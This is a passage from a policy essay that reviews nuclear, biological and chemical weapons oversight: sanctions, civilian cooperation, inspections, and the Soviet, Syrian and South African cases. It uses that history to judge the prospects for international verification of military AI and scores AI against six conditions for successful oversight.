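His explanation is another selection effect. A country that depends on the United States for trade and protection has a lot to lose, so it never starts a weapons programme. Only isolated governments go ahead, and sanctions hurt them least. The sanctions that Washington actually imposes therefore nearly always fail.

Sanctions against a running programme succeeded in three of 22 cases, or 14%, according to *Roundtable XI-9* (Saunders, Coe and colleagues, 2019), a set of reviews of Miller's later book. Fuhrmann, one of the reviewers, compares this to counting speeding tickets, which is a poor way to judge whether fines work because the drivers they deter never get one. Imposed sanctions can still work if they surprise the target. South Korea and Taiwan, for instance, had started their programmes before the American laws made punishment likely.

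The timing fits Miller's account. Brown University's profile *Nicholas Miller*, written as he finished his doctorate, reports that nearly a dozen countries started nuclear weapons programmes between 1960 and 1980, and only a couple in the decades that followed. But the NPT also came into force in 1970, and the main suppliers of nuclear technology began to coordinate their export rules in 1975. Miller found much the same pattern when he took NPT membership into account. The effect of the threat of sanctions is harder to separate from that of the supplier controls, which began at nearly the same time.

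Andrew Coe, another reviewer, thinks Miller neglects the Soviet Union. He argues that if Washington had let its friends have the bomb, Moscow would have done the same for its own. President Kennedy worried that Israel's reactor might lead Egypt to ask the Soviets for help with a weapon. Both superpowers would have lost influence and neither would have gained much, so they cooperated to keep the bomb from everyone else. This is one of the more hopeful precedents for Washington and Beijing, because the superpowers cooperated despite being rivals. But they were limiting other countries' weapons, and both went on building their own.

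A threat also needs a credible promise that compliance will bring relief. In CNAS's *The Eroding Value of Nonproliferation Sanctions* (2019), Miller argues that the United States has badly damaged that promise. Iraq dismantled its weapons programmes after the 1991 war, but the sanctions stayed and the United States invaded in 2003. Libya gave up its programme in return for sanctions relief, and eight years later the United States backed the air campaign that overthrew its leader. In 2018, the United States left the nuclear deal with Iran and reimposed sanctions, although the evidence still showed that Iran was complying.

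Countries that depend on American chips might respond to a threat of sanctions as South Korea and Taiwan did, though the two leading AI powers would have much less to fear.

### When sharing technology backfires

Under the NPT, countries that forgo nuclear weapons get access to civilian nuclear technology, and several designs for AI oversight include a similar bargain for other countries. A body of research suggests that this access can advance the weapons programmes it is meant to prevent.

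Fuhrmann (2009), in *Spreading Temptation*, compared countries' weapons programmes with the civilian nuclear cooperation agreements they had signed. Countries that received help were more likely to pursue nuclear weapons and eventually to acquire them, even when the help seemed harmless, such as training scientists or supplying a research reactor. Fuhrmann concluded that "proliferation-proof" assistance does not exist.

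The IAEA, which carries out nuclear inspections, also runs a technical cooperation programme that supports civilian nuclear projects in member states. *Talking Peace, Making Weapons* (Brown and Kaplow, 2014) examined those projects from 1972 onwards. It found that countries that received help related to the nuclear fuel cycle, which includes enriching uranium and handling used fuel, were significantly more likely to seek nuclear weapons.

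Selection may be at work here too, since a government that already wants a bomb has good reason to ask for help with the fuel cycle. *Civilian Nuclear Cooperation and the Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons* (Bluth, Kroenig and colleagues, 2010) challenged Fuhrmann's article the year after it appeared. In his own research, Matthew Kroenig had traced the danger to sensitive help, such as with enrichment, which is a much smaller category than civilian assistance as a whole.

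Hymans (2011) used the history of Yugoslavia under Tito to argue that civilian nuclear cooperation may often hold back a developing country's ability to build weapons. One case cannot overturn a statistical pattern, but it shows that more assistance does not necessarily bring a country closer to building a bomb.

Miller accepts that nuclear power makes a state more technically able to build weapons, but argues in *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation* (2017) that its political effects make proliferation less likely. According to a summary by Harvard's Belfer Center, a state with reactors is easier to spy on and has more to lose from sanctions, which can cripple its power supply. This restraint weakens if the nuclear supplier loses its place in the market, as the declining American industry has.

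These findings are compatible because help gives a state the means to build a weapon, while continued dependence on the supplier gives it a reason not to. Coe makes a related point about rewards in general, arguing that American inducements failed to stop France and Pakistan because both expected to receive them whatever they did.

For AI, the form of the help would therefore matter a great deal. A country that rents computing time from American or Chinese companies can lose access as soon as it breaks the rules, while one that owns its chips keeps them, though it will eventually need new ones. Developers of open-weight models cannot cut off anyone who has downloaded them.

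### Biological weapons without inspectors

The Biological Weapons Convention opened for signature in 1972 and bans the development, production and stockpiling of biological weapons. It has no inspectors. A party that suspects another of a violation can ask for consultations or complain to the UN Security Council.

President Richard Nixon had already renounced American biological weapons in 1969, so the United States gave up nothing more by joining the Biological Weapons Convention. The Soviet Union, one of the treaty's three official sponsors, used it as cover. In the early 1970s, it set up Biopreparat, which appeared to be a civilian drug and vaccine organisation but developed germs for the military. Tens of thousands of people worked in the wider programme.

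Outsiders had their best chance to discover the Soviet biological weapons programme in April 1979, when anthrax leaked from a military laboratory in the city of Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. The United States asked for an explanation, and the Soviet government blamed contaminated meat. American scientists had no access to the city and argued for years about whether this was plausible. The programme became known through people who had worked in it. Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of one of its institutes, fled to Britain in 1989, and Ken Alibek, a senior manager, left for the United States in 1992. President Boris Yeltsin admitted to the programme that year.

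Inspectors might not have caught the programme, although *Governing dual-use technologies* treats the case mainly as evidence of what happens without verification. Inspections would certainly have raised the risk of exposure, since large fermenters and animal-testing halls are hard to explain away on every visit. But UN inspectors with sweeping powers needed four years to get Iraq to admit that it had made germ weapons. A laboratory can remove the evidence quickly, and it can claim that its equipment is for making vaccines.

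The parties to the Biological Weapons Convention have tried to add a verification system. The last big effort collapsed in 2001, when the United States rejected the draft, partly because inspections might expose companies' secrets. For now, parties submit voluntary yearly reports on their laboratories and research.

In September 2025, President Trump told the UN General Assembly that his government would lead an effort to enforce the Biological Weapons Convention by pioneering "an AI verification system that everyone can trust". The US government published few details. A working group of the treaty's members met that December but produced only draft reports, which proposed a further working group on compliance and verification. By the end of 2025, the offer had not led to a system or an agreement to build one.

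Georgetown Security Studies Review's *How Would an AI Verification System Work in the Biological Weapons Convention?* suggests a modest use for AI. Software could compare member states' yearly reports with scientific papers, purchases and budgets, and flag changes worth asking about, such as an abrupt fall in publications from a busy laboratory. Human analysts would then decide whether to raise the matter.

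The software would have little public data to analyse. In the year covered by the treaty office's 2025 report, 113 parties filed reports and 74 of them restricted access to theirs, leaving 39 public reports, or about one for every five members. A system trained on public data would therefore mostly examine the countries that disclose the most. It would probably not have helped expose Biopreparat, because Biopreparat's managers would have written the Soviet Union's reports.

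### Chemical weapons with inspectors

The Chemical Weapons Convention, which now has 193 member countries, came into force in 1997 with an inspectorate, the OPCW. Eight members together declared about 72,000 tonnes of chemical agents. OPCW inspectors checked the stocks and watched as the owners destroyed them. Russia finished in 2017, and the United States finished in July 2023, eleven years after the treaty's final deadline. No other treaty has led to the verified destruction of an entire declared class of weapons on this scale.

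The Chemical Weapons Convention was only partly responsible for the destruction of declared chemical weapons. The United States and Russia owned more than nine tenths of the declared stocks, and both had already lost interest in them. Congress ordered the destruction of the ageing American stock in 1985, eight years before the convention opened for signature. Chemical weapons are hard to use in battle because the wind can blow them back and protective suits reduce their effect on a trained army. But the convention's inspectors gave each country good evidence that the other was destroying its weapons, which a national decision alone could not have done.

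The Chemical Weapons Convention has been less effective against undeclared stocks. Syria joined in 2013, after a sarin attack near Damascus killed hundreds of people and the United States threatened air strikes. It declared about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals, and an international operation removed them within a year. In April 2017, sarin killed more than 80 people in Khan Shaykhun, and a joint investigation by the UN and the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) held the Syrian government responsible. Syria kept amending its declaration as inspectors found gaps in it. After Bashar al-Assad's government fell in December 2024, the OPCW said that more than 100 sites might have been connected with the programme, far more than Assad had declared.

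Any member of the Chemical Weapons Convention can demand a challenge inspection of another. According to *Governing dual-use technologies*, the inspection can begin within 12 hours of notice and the suspected state cannot refuse it. Formally, this is a stronger power than any the IAEA has, yet no government used it in the treaty's first 25 years. Accusing another state is a serious diplomatic step, and an inspection that finds nothing would embarrass the accuser.

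Oversight still worked better in Syria than in the Soviet Union. The inspectors probably missed a small part of Syria's arsenal, but they removed most of it and kept the rest under suspicion by asking questions. Removing most of an arsenal is a large gain when the weapons kill in proportion to their quantity. The gain would be smaller for AI, because a single hidden copy of a model is as capable as the original.

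### South Africa opens its records

South Africa built its nuclear weapons outside the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT). It had six finished bombs when F. W. de Klerk became president in 1989. He ended the programme the following year, and engineers took the bombs apart, melted down the uranium and destroyed most of the design documents. South Africa joined the NPT in July 1991 as a state without nuclear weapons. De Klerk first told the public about the bombs in March 1993.

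The inspectors could not watch South Africa dismantle its bombs, so they had to check afterwards that not enough uranium was missing to make one. They went through years of operating records from the enrichment plant, calculated how much highly enriched uranium it could have made, and compared this with the amount in store. They visited the workshops, questioned the staff and made sure that South Africa disabled its unused test shafts in the Kalahari desert. The government let them go almost anywhere they asked. They found nothing to suggest that the declared stock was incomplete.

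Neither oversight nor American sanctions, which Miller's count lists as a failure, stopped South Africa's weapons programme. South Africa gave it up because Cuban troops were leaving Angola, the Cold War was ending and apartheid was close to its end. Inspectors made the decision believable to other countries. They could do that because the government wanted to convince those countries, which was seldom true in Iraq, Iran or North Korea.

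A state that gave up a military AI programme could hand over its chips and computing logs and make its staff available for interviews. Inspectors could then estimate roughly how much training the chips had done, but they could not rule out a hidden copy of the model weights in the way that nuclear inspectors could largely rule out missing uranium.

### Conditions for success

Six features recur in the places where oversight did well. The table sets out the evidence for each and scores AI on it.

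| Condition | Evidence from earlier weapons | Score for AI | Evidence for the score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Scarce inputs | A nuclear bomb needs enriched uranium or plutonium. A laboratory can grow germs from a tiny sample. | High for training a frontier model, low for running one | Barnett's figures are 10,000 to 100,000 GPUs for training, but only a few for running the finished model. |
| Visible facilities | An enrichment plant is hard to mistake for anything else. Soviet germ laboratories looked civilian. | Medium | A cluster of 10,000 H100 chips needs about 14 megawatts, but it looks the same from outside whatever it computes. |
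| Slow progress | Eight kilograms of plutonium has been a useful standard for decades. | Low | The compute needed for a given capability falls at least threefold a year on the estimates Barnett cites. Fujimoto and Benz note that AI may change while diplomats are still negotiating. |
| Few suppliers | Nuclear suppliers agreed on export rules, although smugglers got around them. | High for chips, low for models | A few companies make advanced chips, though one broker reportedly moved about 240,000 banned ones into China. Anyone can download an open-weight model. |
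| Limited military value | The largest owners of chemical weapons had lost interest in them. | Low | AI is at the centre of the US military's command strategy, and its rivals are adopting it too. |
| Great-power backing | Washington and Moscow both worked to stop the spread of nuclear weapons. | Low, with some movement | China and the United States have a dialogue and an incident channel, but have agreed to no inspections. |

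There have been too few regimes to show how much each of the six conditions matters, but none looks strictly necessary. Members of the chemical weapons treaty have destroyed their declared stocks, even though many of the ingredients of chemical weapons are ordinary industrial goods. Nuclear weapons have enormous military value, yet most countries that could build them have not. The United States reduced that value for many of its allies by promising to defend them.

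Most armies found biological weapons unreliable, but the Soviet Union still built them in bulk, so limited military value is not enough to stop a programme. Outsiders also had little to look for in the weapons' inputs and facilities. Chemical and biological technology score alike on Vaynman and Volpe's scales, so the difference between the two weapons treaties must come partly from other factors, such as the inspectors and the attitudes of the states with the largest stockpiles.

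Great-power backing is probably the condition that deserves extra weight, if any does. Both superpowers supported nuclear non-proliferation and chemical disarmament, but one of them was secretly violating the biological treaty. According to Bell et al. (2023), backing the nuclear regime took a lot of work. The United States pressed reluctant states to join the NPT, used its role in civilian nuclear energy as leverage, worked with the Soviet Union, and persuaded Ukraine, Belarus and Kazakhstan to give up the weapons they inherited. Bell et al. list American material power first among the reasons this effort succeeded.

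US support for nuclear oversight wavered after the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan in 1979. The United States needed Pakistan's help, so it put less pressure on Pakistan over its nuclear programme. Pakistan tested a bomb in 1998.

AI does best on the conditions that concern chips and worst on those that concern models and politics. In training, AI resembles nuclear technology, but a finished model is more like a germ culture, which can be regrown from a small sample. A government could also order its own nuclear laboratories to comply, whereas it would have to get private AI companies to accept inspection.

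### What the record implies for each route

Most of the statistical evidence concerns governments that consider building a weapon in secret, so it bears most directly on covert military use. It gives some reason for optimism about middle-sized countries, since inspections and the fear of sanctions seem to have restrained states like these. Many of them will also depend on foreign chips for years. There is much less reason for optimism about the two leading powers. The Soviet biological programme, the closest historical match to a great power hiding military work in a civilian industry, lasted nearly two decades before a defector exposed it. Nuclear programmes also took years and thousands of workers, whereas an army that borrows a civilian data centre for a few weeks gives other countries much less time to notice.

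The precedents for stopping open military use are the weakest. The NPT let its five nuclear powers keep their arsenals, and two of them, China and France, did not join until 1992. India, Pakistan and Israel never joined. States that gave up weapons they already relied on did so mainly when the weapons had lost their value, as with the American and Russian chemical stocks, or when domestic politics changed, as in South Africa. Agreements between rivals, such as New START, limited numbers for a time but left the weapons in service. The record therefore gives little support to a general ban on military AI, but more to bans on uses that armies do not much want, such as letting a machine decide whether to launch nuclear weapons.

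The studies of treaties and sanctions use data on governments, so they leave out non-state use. One relevant case is the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo, which released sarin on the Tokyo subway in March 1995 and killed 13 people. It had recruited science graduates, bought its chemicals through front companies and built its own factory, in a country with an effective government. The Chemical Weapons Convention was not yet in force. If it had been, it would have helped mainly by requiring Japan to outlaw such work and monitor sales of certain chemicals. The cult had also sprayed anthrax over part of Tokyo in 1993, but hurt nobody because it used a harmless vaccine strain.

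Aum's failure with anthrax suggests that lack of skill has protected the public at least as much as any treaty. Capable AI models could supply some of that skill, and Fuhrmann's finding about the training of nuclear scientists shows that knowledge given for peaceful purposes can contribute to weapons programmes. Oversight of governments can still help indirectly. If a country hosts large data centres that depend on American chips, the threat of losing those chips might persuade it to guard dangerous models against theft, though this would not stop a group that had already downloaded one.
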